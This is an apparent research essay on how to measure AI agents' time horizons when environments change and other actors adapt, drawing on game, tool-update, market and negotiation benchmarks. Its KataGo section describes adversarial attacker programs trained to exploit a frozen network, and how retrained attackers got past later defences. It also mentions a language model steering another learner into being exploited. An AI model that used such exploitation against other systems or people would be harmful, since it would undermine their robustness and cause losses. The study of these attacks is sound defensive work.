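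Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its success at carrying out long sequences of actions from 31.9% to 69.2%, but reduced its success on deadline tasks from 5.2% to zero. Some deadline tasks also required two actions at nearly the same moment, which the scaffold couldn't do.

A still faster environment reverses the ranking of models. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shooting game that either waits for the agent's decision or advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds without waiting. If the agent has not decided in time, its character stands still. In the single-player level, the agent collects coins while gun turrets fire at it. The turrets follow fixed rules, so nothing in this level learns from the agent. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

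| Player | Typical time per decision | Game waits | Every 250 ms | Every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Simple rule-based program | Under 0.001 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At the 250-millisecond setting, the game advances 13 times while Gemini makes one decision. Qwen is much weaker than Gemini when the game pauses for each decision, but at this setting it can keep up and scores higher. A program with a few hand-written rules beats all three models at both speeds.

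To check that delay was responsible, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen at the 250-millisecond setting and added artificial delays. With three extra seconds per decision, its average score across the game's four levels fell from 0.33 to 0.12. In the team version of the game, they also gave Gemini a scaffold with memory and several rounds of reasoning. This improved its play when the game paused for each decision, but made it worse at the 40-millisecond setting, because each decision took nearly six seconds.

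A three-second delay can get an agent killed in a shooting game, but it doesn't matter in most jobs that take a person a day. Slowness will therefore limit agents much more when they handle live conversations or outages than when they work on shared code. Developers can also make agents faster with better hardware or smaller models, but that won't necessarily make them better at noticing changes.

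### Can existing models do this without training?

A different scaffold might fix much of the slowness. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that current models can already respond to events while they think, but that the usual cycle of reading, thinking and acting prevents it. Their software runs several copies of a model at once with shared memory, so one copy can watch for events or act while another continues to reason. They tested it with Qwen 3.x models that had no special training for this.

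The models could use a missing detail of a mathematics problem that arrived partway through their reasoning, and could adjust when the researchers replaced a faulty image with a corrected one. In two scenarios in the video game Doom, the new set-up reacted much faster than an agent that stopped to think before each move, and kept the benefits of reasoning. On 34 tasks of spotting faults in a live stream of system logs, it got 19 right. An agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right but took more than twice as many computing steps.

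These results are good evidence that language models don't have to take turns with their environment, but much weaker evidence that they can notice changes themselves. In the mathematics and image tests, the software gives the agent the new information, and in the image test it also announces the change. The model is far from reliable when it has to spot events itself. On football videos, it scored between 0.61 and 0.68 at telling frames with a new event from other frames, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That still beat a model trained specifically for video streams, which scored 0.56.

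Agents can also focus on the wrong events. The larger of the two log-monitoring models processed unrelated faults, fell behind the stream and scored below 10% when its instructions lacked a paragraph telling it to consider only resource problems. Yakushev and colleagues present their game results as a basic capability and do not claim the best known performance. Their work suggests that better scaffolds could quickly reduce failures from slow replanning, while failures to notice changes may need better models or training.

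### Does more change always hurt?

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) found cases in which disruption seemed to help. In their game, the agent moves around a small grid, sees only the 25 squares centred on itself, and must collect three keys and leave through a door. The game script changes how reliable and costly actions are every 25 steps, and moves the agent to a fixed landmark every 50 steps. After 100 steps, it impairs the agent's movement and senses. Dangerous squares also spread, and some of what the agent sees is wrong.

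With all of these changes switched on, four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) won between 34% and 50% of games on a 6×6 grid and between 26% and 38% on a 10×10 grid. Qwen3 won one of 150 games. Longer games expose an agent to more changes. Wins on the small grid took 23 to 43 steps on average, which means many ended before the game first moved the agent. But a larger grid is harder even without changes, and the study has no undisturbed games at each size for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from change.

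The researchers then switched on one disturbance at a time. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the script moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this showed it new parts of the grid. Moderate errors in what the agent saw also appeared to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But the researchers ran only five games per setting. An agent with a true win rate of 60% will win all five about 8% of the time, and two or fewer about 32% of the time. With four models and several settings for each disturbance, chance alone should make win rates rise and fall across settings. Some changes do help agents, but this study is weak evidence of how common they are.

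### Tools that change between tasks

An agent's tools can also change between tasks. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MCPEvol-Bench* using MCP servers, which are programs that give language models tools such as a train ticket search. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite 123 servers over five rounds, imitating updates they had seen in real servers. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions from the third and fifth rounds. Another model scored their work from 1 to 10.

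Between the original and the fifth round, scores fell from 7.2 to 6.2 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 7.2 to 6.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Small edits could cause serious mistakes. For example, after the ticket tool's description changed, an agent began looking up station codes first, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains.

Each run uses one version of the servers throughout, so this is a distribution shift, and the agent has no old plan to give up. Scores may also have fallen simply because Liu and colleagues created the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that looked solvable with them, which puts any other version at a disadvantage. The same models also did worse with genuine older versions than with current ones. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 6.6 with the historical servers and 7.6 with the current ones. This fits a mismatch between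 tasks and tools better than a special difficulty with new tools.

Their survey of real servers helps us judge how soon such changes will start to happen during tasks. Developers had altered or removed 55% of their original tools by the latest versions. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 73% to 52%. At that rate, a three-month project that relied on four working servers would have roughly a three in four chance of losing at least one, if they failed independently. A one-day task would rarely be affected.

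### Are newer agents closing the gap?

To estimate a slope, we need scores from several generations of models in both conditions. Only Gaia2 and MCPEvol-Bench come close to providing them. In Gaia2, we can compare tasks that require adapting to events with two kinds that don't, which involve searching for information and carrying out long sequences of actions.

| Model | Released | Long sequences | Search | Adapting to events |
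|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.3% | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 31.9% | 26.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 69.2% | 79.6% | 40.4% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with high reasoning, success rose by about 61 percentage points on each of the simpler kinds of task and by 34 on adapting to events. The gap between these gains is smaller in terms of time horizons. On METR's usual curve, with a β of 0.6, the gains correspond to 5.4 doublings of the time horizon for long sequences, 4.9 for search and 3.9 for adapting to events, so horizons for adapting would have grown about a quarter more slowly than for the other two.

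The result depends on which version of GPT-5 we use. With minimal reasoning, the same calculation gives 2.7, 0.9 and 2.1 doublings, so progress on adapting falls between the other two. Much of the apparent lag may therefore arise because long reasoning helps more with searches and long sequences than with adapting. The tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to change, and two models are a poor basis for a trend.

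MCPEvol-Bench uses the same tasks in both conditions and includes more generations, but its environment changes between tasks, not during them. The table shows task-completion scores out of 10.

| Model | Released | Original servers | After five rounds of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.24 | 4.43 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 5.79 | 5.07 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 6.28 | 5.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
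| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | September 2025 | 6.40 | 5.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 7.22 | 6.18 |

OpenAI's models improved almost as much on the changed servers (1.81 marks) as on the originals (1.99). The lag between performance on the originals and on the changed servers has also shortened. GPT-5.1 did about as well on the changed servers as GPT-4o had on the originals 18 months earlier, while GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.1's result on the originals from four months earlier. From one Anthropic Sonnet model to the next, the gain was 0.82 marks on the originals and a little over half that, 0.46, on the changed servers. That comparison covers five months and includes a change of reasoning mode. The marks also come from a judge and aren't success rates, so we can't convert them into time horizons.

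Async-RBench doesn't compare successive generations of agents, but its results show whether stronger agents lose more. The four agents with the highest batched success lost 3.4 points on average, from a base of 40%, and the other five lost 4.0 points, from a base of 22%. This is some evidence that the gap doesn't widen as agents improve. In AdaExploreBench, the loss mostly grew with ability, though GPT-6 Sol was an exception. This was partly because the weakest models hardly learned the rule, so a comparison that starts with very weak models can show a widening gap even if better models later close it.

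None of these benchmarks can give a doubling time for horizons in changing environments. They did not measure how long people take on the tasks in each condition, so there is no horizon to track. AdaExploreBench, ROAR and the grid study also don't follow one line of comparable models across generations. Async-RBench scores only one event per task and AdaExploreBench changes the rule only once per episode, so neither can detect whether horizons reach a ceiling because longer tasks meet more changes, as they do in the busy-code model.

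Detecting such a ceiling would require tasks lasting from perhaps an hour to a week, with changes arriving at a steady rate, and at least three or four generations of models with equivalent scaffolds. Async-RBench needed 600 runs per agent in each condition to measure a loss of a few points, so this would be expensive, especially for week-long tasks.

### Scripted and live changes

Such a test would also have to use scripted changes, because conditions in a live environment are never the same twice. If one model attempts a task with live servers in March and a newer model attempts it in June, some of the servers will have stopped working in between, and nobody could tell how much of the difference in scores came from the models. Running both models in June would make their scores comparable, but later models would still face different conditions. Liu and colleagues bundled fixed copies of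 their servers for this reason.

A script contains only the changes its designers thought of, and developers can train on it. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 to be usable for training and expect future models trained this way to solve it eventually. AdaExploreBench comes with 1,000 training episodes. Agents may need such training after so much practice in static environments, but a rising score could also mean that they have learned the kinds of changes typical of one script. Testing them on new changes of a different kind would help show whether they have become better at adapting in general.

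What triggers the events also matters. In Gaia2 and ROAR, events follow a clock, so a fast agent may finish before the next one. In Async-RBench, they depend mainly on how far the task has progressed, and in AdaExploreBench, on how many decisions the agent has made. Agents can't avoid events in these two benchmarks by working faster, which makes it easier to compare how well they repair their plans but leaves out an advantage that fast agents would have in real work.

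Replaying a record of real changes avoids some of these problems. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale with their historical servers, but many old versions no longer ran, which left them with 50 versions covering 86 tasks. A recording can reproduce changes that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as a colleague renaming a function, but not the moves of a rival who responds to the agent.

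## What does a time horizon mean when other actors adapt?

A time horizon can track progress because the tasks used to measure it stay equally hard. If a new agent repairs a program that an older agent could not repair, the new agent must be better, since the program is the same. Success at negotiating a contract or keeping market share also depends on who the other actors are and what they have learned, partly from dealing with earlier agents.

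### Tasks without a fixed difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's method as one case of a general procedure. The evaluator labels each task with something measurable (here, the time people need), works out how the label relates to the task's difficulty for AIs, and expresses an agent's ability as the label of the tasks it passes half the time. For this to be valid, the label must have the same objective meaning for every task. They assume METR's software tasks meet this condition, but warn that human time may not be the best label in other fields, such as robotics.

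The time a person needs to complete a negotiation can change as the other side gains experience. Suppose a person needs three hours to talk a kettle supplier's new sales manager into a 10% discount. A year later, the manager has seen all the usual tactics, and the same discount takes three working days, or 24 hours of work. An agent that gets the discount in half its attempts has a time horizon of either 3 hours or 24 hours, depending on when the evaluator timed people.

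*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a fictional software company for 500 days against a competitor that keeps raising the quality customers expect. Some of these rises follow a preset schedule. Others respond to the agent, adding between 20% and 50% of the quality the agent has added. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company, a weaker competitor generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier. The comparison covers only one model and uses its best run for the standard setting, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Still, the difficulty of the same 500-day job clearly depends on the competitor, even though this one follows a fixed rule and never learns.

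METR's averages over repeated attempts also depend on each attempt starting under the same conditions, which doesn't happen when other actors learn from earlier attempts. If four people negotiate with the sales manager one after another, the fourth faces someone who has practised on the other three. The average time then depends on the order in which they went.

Some tasks, such as holding 20% of the kettle market, have no end point. An evaluator can add one by asking the agent to hold that share for one quarter, but then the task takes everyone a quarter, whether rivals barely compete or start a price war, and its length no longer indicates its difficulty. Length can fail to predict success even in software. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the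 hours the job takes.

For endless tasks, a failure rate makes more sense than a horizon. An agent with a 10% chance of losing its market share each quarter will keep it for a median of about six and a half quarters. But that figure assumes rivals don't get better at taking it over time.

### Improvement that looks like none

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that each learner therefore faces a nonstationary environment, which is also known as the moving-target problem. Most learning methods assume that the environment does not change during learning.

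For example, suppose that holding firm in a negotiation earns £10 if the other side gives way and nothing if it doesn't, while a compromise always earns £6. If the other side gives way 80% of the time, holding firm earns £8 on average, so the agent should hold firm. But if the other side learns to give way only 40% of the time, holding firm earns £4 on average, and the agent should compromise. The rules and the agent's skill haven't changed, but its old strategy now earns half as much. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in conversations between language-model agents, where the partner adapts to whichever strategy the agent picks. Its method chooses strategies partly at random and gives recent results more weight.

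Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning methods by how they deal with such changes. The simplest ignore them. Others discard old experience, prepare responses to a set of known opponent types, or learn a model of the opponent as they go. The most sophisticated also consider how the opponent is modelling the learner. That ability is useless against a scripted opponent but may be essential against a rival firm, so tests with opponents that don't adapt can miss it.

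The survey also points out that regret, the usual measure of a bandit learner's performance, works poorly against an adaptive opponent. If the agent had charged a different price on Monday, its rival might have acted differently on Tuesday, so one can't tell from the record what better choices would have earned.

As a result, an agent can improve without its results improving. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, warn that a useful change to an agent's strategy can look like a failure if its opponents grew stronger at the same time. Researchers who evolve competing populations of simulated creatures have long called this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains that when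 neither side's success changes, both may have stopped improving or both may be improving equally fast.

The Elo system, best known for rating chess players, makes the difference easy to calculate. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the model gives that player a win probability of

p(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose an agent starts level with its rivals and gains 200 points a year.

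| Rivals' gain per year | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 150 points | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| 200 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 250 points | 50% | 43% | 36% |

The agent's absolute ability improves equally fast in every row, but the trend in its relative success depends as much on its rivals as on the agent itself.

Elo uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's method, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. With a β of 0.6, doubling an agent's horizon improves its odds of success as much as gaining 104 Elo points. The agent in the table therefore improves by the equivalent of 1.9 doublings a year, slightly faster than METR's original trend of one doubling about every seven months. If its rivals improve at the same rate, its horizon on static tasks could grow quickly without any gain in the market.

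An agent's time horizon might still grow when its rivals improve. Suppose that a person needs 10 hours of preparation to win half of all negotiations against a rival, and that each doubling of preparation is worth 100 points. If the rival gains 400 points over two years, the person then needs 160 hours. An agent that started out winning half the time and also gained 400 points still wins half the time, but the task now takes a person 160 hours. The agent's horizon has therefore grown sixteenfold if the evaluator times people again, but it remains 10 hours if the evaluator keeps the old human times.

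At some point, extra preparation may stop helping. People can no longer beat the best chess programs however long they think, so there is no human completion time for winning such a game. A time horizon measured against rivals that use AI could become undefined in the same way.

### When using a model changes its data

An agent can change its environment even if nobody is trying to beat it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the current one helped produce.

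A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. Companies usually look for such a model, whether they know it or not, by deploying a model, collecting new data, retraining and repeating.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the model's error around its best setting, so a high γ means that the data determine that setting precisely. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds. *Performative Prediction: Past and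 Future* (2023) gives the intuition that each retraining must improve the model more than the resulting shift in the data worsens it.

Suppose a shop uses a model to forecast a rival's average price for a kettle, and charges that price. The rival then charges £10 plus half the shop's price. If the model forecasts £40, the rival charges £30. The retrained model forecasts £30, and the rival charges £25, then £22.50, and so on towards £20, where the forecast matches the rival's price. If the model minimises squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1 for the forecasts to converge. Here it is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to £20. If the rival instead changed its price by £1.20 for each £1 change in the shop's, a forecast that started slightly off would move a fifth further from the matching price each round.

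At a stable point, an agent meets the same conditions in use as in training, so a horizon measured there would still apply the next time. Before then, a test measures the agent under the conditions left behind by the previous model. In the example, a model tested on data from the £40 round would be off by £5 as soon as the shop started using it.

A stable model may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants look risky and would default 70% of the time if the bank's forecast had no effect, while the other half would default 30% of the time. For every percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the true rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable forecast for the risky group is 75%, which matches the rate at which the group then defaults. A forecast of 83%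 is less accurate, because only 77% of the group then default, but it has a lower average squared error. This is because pushing the two groups further apart makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. Scoring models on this error would therefore reward the bank for causing more defaults in the risky group.

The theorem covers only some of the situations agents will meet. The error functions of large neural networks are not strongly convex, and without strong convexity retraining can fail to converge, however small the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it. A rival that learns from experience violates this assumption, because it will respond differently the second time it faces the same model.

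Stability is harder to achieve with several learners. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that when several decision-makers predict the same outcome, their models can converge, but can also become unstable or even chaotic if their updates are too large. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives a general condition for convergence, using a matrix of how strongly each learner's deployment can move every other learner's best response. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each round, is below 1.

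For example, suppose each shop changes its price by 60p for every £1 change in a rival's. With two shops, a disturbance shrinks to 60% of its size each round and dies out. With three, each shop responds to two rivals, so the same disturbance can grow by 20% a round, even though no shop reacts more strongly to any one rival. A trial with one agent in a market could therefore go smoothly and still be weak evidence of how that market would behave once every firm has an agent.

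### Partners who adapt

Other actors' adaptation can help or hurt the agent. In pure competition, whatever one side gains the other loses, so a rival's learning makes the task harder. But a colleague who wants the agent to succeed can learn to phrase requests clearly and check the parts the agent usually gets wrong, which raises the agent's success rate even if the agent doesn't improve.

Whether this lengthens the time horizon depends on what the colleague learns. Clearer requests help people finish sooner too, so the task counts as shorter. If the colleague learns the habits of one particular agent, only that agent benefits. Its horizon grows, but that horizon now describes the agent and colleague together. A new model might do worse with the same colleague at first, even if it is otherwise better, because the colleague still expects the old model's mistakes.

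Most business relationships mix competition and cooperation. A shop and its supplier both want a deal, but each wants the better half of it. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that learning agents came to cooperate if they trained with varied partners, and to defect if they trained only with each other. Varied partners forced the agents to adapt quickly, which made them easy to extort. When two such agents tried to extort each other, the pressure pushed both towards cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed that a small language model could steer another learner into being exploited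 in competitive games and towards higher joint rewards in cooperative ones.

Mixed motives also make it unclear what counts as a pass. An agent that secures 60% of a £100 gain gets a larger share than one that accepts half of a £200 gain, but it earns £60 rather than £100. The same agent could have a long or short horizon depending on whether the evaluator scores the share or the money.

### Ways to repair the measure

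The simplest solution is to keep the opponents fixed. The evaluator saves a pool of opponents, times people against it and runs every generation of agents against it. Each task then has a fixed difficulty again, so a time horizon means what it does in METR's work. Zhang and colleagues use saved opponents to decide whether an agent should adopt a new strategy. The old and new strategies face the same past opponents under the same random conditions, and the agent switches only if the new strategy outearns the old one by a large enough margin.

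But a frozen pool leaves out the opponents' response, which was the reason for the test. Beating old opponents also doesn't guarantee beating others. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that evolved predators and prey against either all of the other side's past champions or only the latest one. The first group was better at outperforming its own ancestors, but in some circumstances it lost to the second. Developers who train agents against a public pool could produce the same result. To guard against this, evaluators could hold back opponents from separate training runs, as Miconi and Channon do.

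An evaluator could also use opponents that learn during a run, and reset them before the next one. Every agent then starts under the same conditions but faces an opponent that responds. However, the opponents can't build on what they learned in earlier runs, and their fixed way of learning is a weakness. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that could still adapt within each game, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit how the frozen agent adapted.

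Ratings avoid the need to measure how long humans take on tasks. Agents play one another, and the evaluator calculates ratings from the results. Elo depends only on the differences between agents, so if they all improve by 200 points, no rating has to change. The evaluator therefore needs a reference population from a fixed date, such as the agents available in January 2026, and must keep some of them playing. These old agents eventually become too weak to be informative. An agent 1,000 points ahead should win 99.7% of its games against them, so further progress barely changes its win rate. The evaluator then has to link distant generations through those in between, which adds error at each step.

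A single rating also assumes that superiority is transitive. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time. But Miconi and Channon note that A may lose to C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings can't be converted into hours either, unless the rated population includes people who have prepared for an hour, a day or a month. An agent's horizon could then be the preparation time at which people match its rating.

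The fix that best matches the practical question is to have human teams face the same live opponents as the agent. In the Elo model, this comparison recovers the agent's absolute progress even when its own results are flat. If the agent and its rivals both gain 400 points over two years, the agent still wins half the time, while people who haven't improved win only 9% of the time. If the rivals hadn't improved either, the agent would win 91% of the time and people 50%. In both cases, the agent's odds of winning are ten times those of the people. A firm choosing between an agent and a human team needs to know this advantage, which a flat success rate doesn't show.

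However, live opponents don't stay the same for agents and people. A rival that has spent a year studying agents may be much harder for an agent to beat than for a person, and its behaviour towards each will diverge after the first few moves. Nobody can rerun the comparison two years later, because by then the opponents will have learned more. The comparison also takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, an evaluator needs nearly 400 independent runs on each side. That is possible when each run is a short negotiation, but not when the outcome is a market share that takes a quarter to measure.

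Testing an agent against both frozen and live opponents would show how fast the live opponents are improving. If the agent gains 200 Elo points in a year against a frozen pool, but its success rate against live opponents rises only from 50% to 57%, the Elo formula implies that the live opponents gained about 150 points that year. A forecaster would need that rate to turn a trend in ability into a trend in success.

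## How well do agents do against and alongside actors that adapt?

Running the same agent with actors that stay fixed, and again with actors that adapt, shows how much the adaptation lowers its performance. Few experiments do this, and the best ones use games. Studies of shops and teams of agents are closer to real work, but they usually change several things at once.

### Partners who wait for a lead

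*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A counter divides the room, and every recipe needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can finish a dish alone. The cooks can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements which dish they are making.

The simplest partners are scripts that always make the same dish. The adaptive partners are small neural networks that learned to work with these scripts. The networks don't change during the test, but their actions depend on what the agent has done so far in a round of five meals, including in earlier meals. This lets them adapt to the agent within a round, but they start afresh in the next one.

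The agent was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no training in the game. Its scaffold described the kitchen in text and turned its choices, such as picking up an ingredient, into movements. The researchers tested it in a small kitchen with three recipes and a larger one with six.

| Kitchen | Partner | Recipes the partner can make | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Script | 1 of 3 | 100% |
| Small | Adaptive | 3 of 3 | 89% |
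| Large | Script | 1 of 6 | 100% |
| Large | Adaptive | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The fall from 100% to 33% comes from pairing the agent with a partner that both adapts and has limits the agent can't see. Adaptation alone doesn't explain the whole fall. In the small kitchen, where an adaptive partner could make anything, the agent lost only 11 points, and that gap could be chance (p = 0.06). Neither limited ability alone nor the size of the kitchen explains the fall, because the agent never failed with the scripts, which could make only one dish each.

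This is because the adaptive partners learned in training to wait. When they worked with scripted partners in the large kitchen, they committed to a recipe after the scripted partner in 94% of meals. A scripted partner starts on its dish at once, so the agent can watch and join in, but an adaptive partner gives the agent nothing to go on until the agent makes a move. In the small kitchen the agent can pick any dish and the partner will follow, but in the large one it will probably pick a dish that the partner can't make.

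GPT-6.1 Sol learned from experience. In the large kitchen, its success rate rose from 16% in the first meal of a round to 46% in the fifth. The 33% average therefore partly reflects how little time the agent had with its partner, and longer rounds might have produced a much smaller loss. No condition paired the agent with an adaptive partner in the large kitchen who could make all six dishes, so we can't say how much of the loss would remain if the agent had only adaptation to deal with.

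Biswas and colleagues also trained small networks for the agent's role. Those trained only with scripted partners succeeded in about 95% of meals with scripted partners, but in 35% to 63% with adaptive partners in the small kitchen. The same designs reached 68% to 92% after training with other adaptive partners. In the large kitchen, the researchers' own design reached 77%, more than twice GPT-6.1 Sol's rate. It had learned to hold one ingredient and watch whether the partner fetched the matching one. Much of the drop in success with adaptive partners may therefore come from a lack of practice, and developers can provide that practice in training.

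But practice with one partner may not help with another. When the researchers trained pairs of networks together, each pair succeeded every time, while networks from different pairs succeeded only 19% of the time. Some of these mixed pairs failed even though both networks had learned to make the same dish, apparently because each original pair had developed private signals. An agent that does well with the partners it trained with may therefore have learned only their habits.

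The adaptive partners were programs, and people may adapt differently. In a study with 25 people, the researchers' network delivered 80% of meals, compared with 52% for a rival design trained only with scripts. The researchers did not pair people with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Opponents who study one target

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

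The attacker learned to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, and then to capture the surrounding ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. This worked even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, and one of the researchers learned to do it without a computer's help. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating for each player can't represent who beats whom.

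KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The attackers in the table all use versions of the ring trick, and each one after the first was retrained against a newer KataGo network. For comparison, KataGo needs only about 64 search steps per move to play at a superhuman level.

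| KataGo network | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The defence worked very well against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network beat it in 94.1% of games without using search. Someone who tested only against that attacker, without retraining it, would have concluded that the developer had fixed the problem. The results with retrained attackers show that KataGo had learned to resist only particular versions of the trick.

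Retraining also revealed a different weakness. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 search steps, by luring it into needlessly giving away two stones. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained against this final version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps. A separate attacker, which had not been part of the earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 steps after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo.

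The defence made attacks require more resources and succeed less reliably, but it didn't end them. That separate attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. Changing the type of neural network didn't end the attacks either. A version built on a transformer, the design behind language models, lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing the two designs greatly reduced an existing attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70%. That attacker wasn't retrained against the mixed design, so the result doesn't show how the design would do against one that was.

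KataGo was at a disadvantage compared with a working agent in some ways. Its network stayed fixed while the attacker practised. People can explain the defence to a novice in a few sentences, and could explain it to a language model the same way, but not to KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack but did not test them.

The comparison is uncomfortably close in another way. If a firm's negotiator is a publicly available language model, a rival can rent the same model and practise against it thousands of times before the real meeting, which it usually can't do with a human negotiator.

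### Rivals who rewrite their strategies

An agent built on a language model can adapt without retraining by keeping written notes on strategy and revising them. But after poor results, it is hard to tell whether a revision was bad or was good but met stronger rivals. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy that compares how old and new notes perform against saved opponents. They used two simulated markets, each with four agents that ran the same Qwen3.5 model and revised their notes over 15 generations. In the comparison condition, the agents revised their notes from raw results and adopted every revision.

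One market was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each agent knows what the item is worth to it, a random value v between 0 and 1. Bidding higher wins more often but leaves less profit. If the three rivals bid a fraction k of their own values, a bid of b beats all of them with probability (b/k)³, so the expected profit is

(v − b) × (b/k)³

This is greatest when b is three quarters of v. If all four agents bid this way, none of them can gain by changing.

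The agents started from a rule of bidding about 90%. Those that tested revisions against saved opponents ended an average of 0.057 away from the ideal bid, while those that adopted every revision drifted further from the ideal over time and ended 0.133 away. When the researchers searched for a strategy that could exploit the final agents, the gain was nearly five times as large against the second group.

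The agents that drifted were probably mistaking luck for evidence, because the best bid hardly changed even when their rivals changed their bids. As long as rivals bid a fixed fraction of at least three quarters, the best reply is three quarters, whether they bid 80% or 95%. In the formula, k changes the size of the profit but not which bid maximizes it.

In the other market, firms chose how much to produce, and the best amount does depend on what rivals produce. The distance from the ideal fell in both groups, from 0.109 to 0.065 with testing and from about 0.105 to 0.077 without it. So adapting rivals don't always prevent learning, even when the method is crude.

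Testing made agents far more cautious about adopting revisions. In the auction, the four agents together adopted 0.78 revisions per generation, compared with 3.98 when they adopted everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this caution caused the better results. They also ran no condition in which rivals' notes stayed fixed throughout, so we can't tell how much the rivals' adaptation reduced the agents' performance.

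Results from conversations are similar. Li and colleagues, whose *ALSO* method switches strategies during a dialogue, report an overall gain of 16.6% on a benchmark of simulated social situations. This result compares ways of choosing a strategy when the other side adapts, so it doesn't measure how much easier a partner with a fixed strategy would have been.

### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late or not at all. A model's score is its average result over five runs. Each run starts the simulation over, so suppliers can't use what they learned about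 the model in earlier runs.

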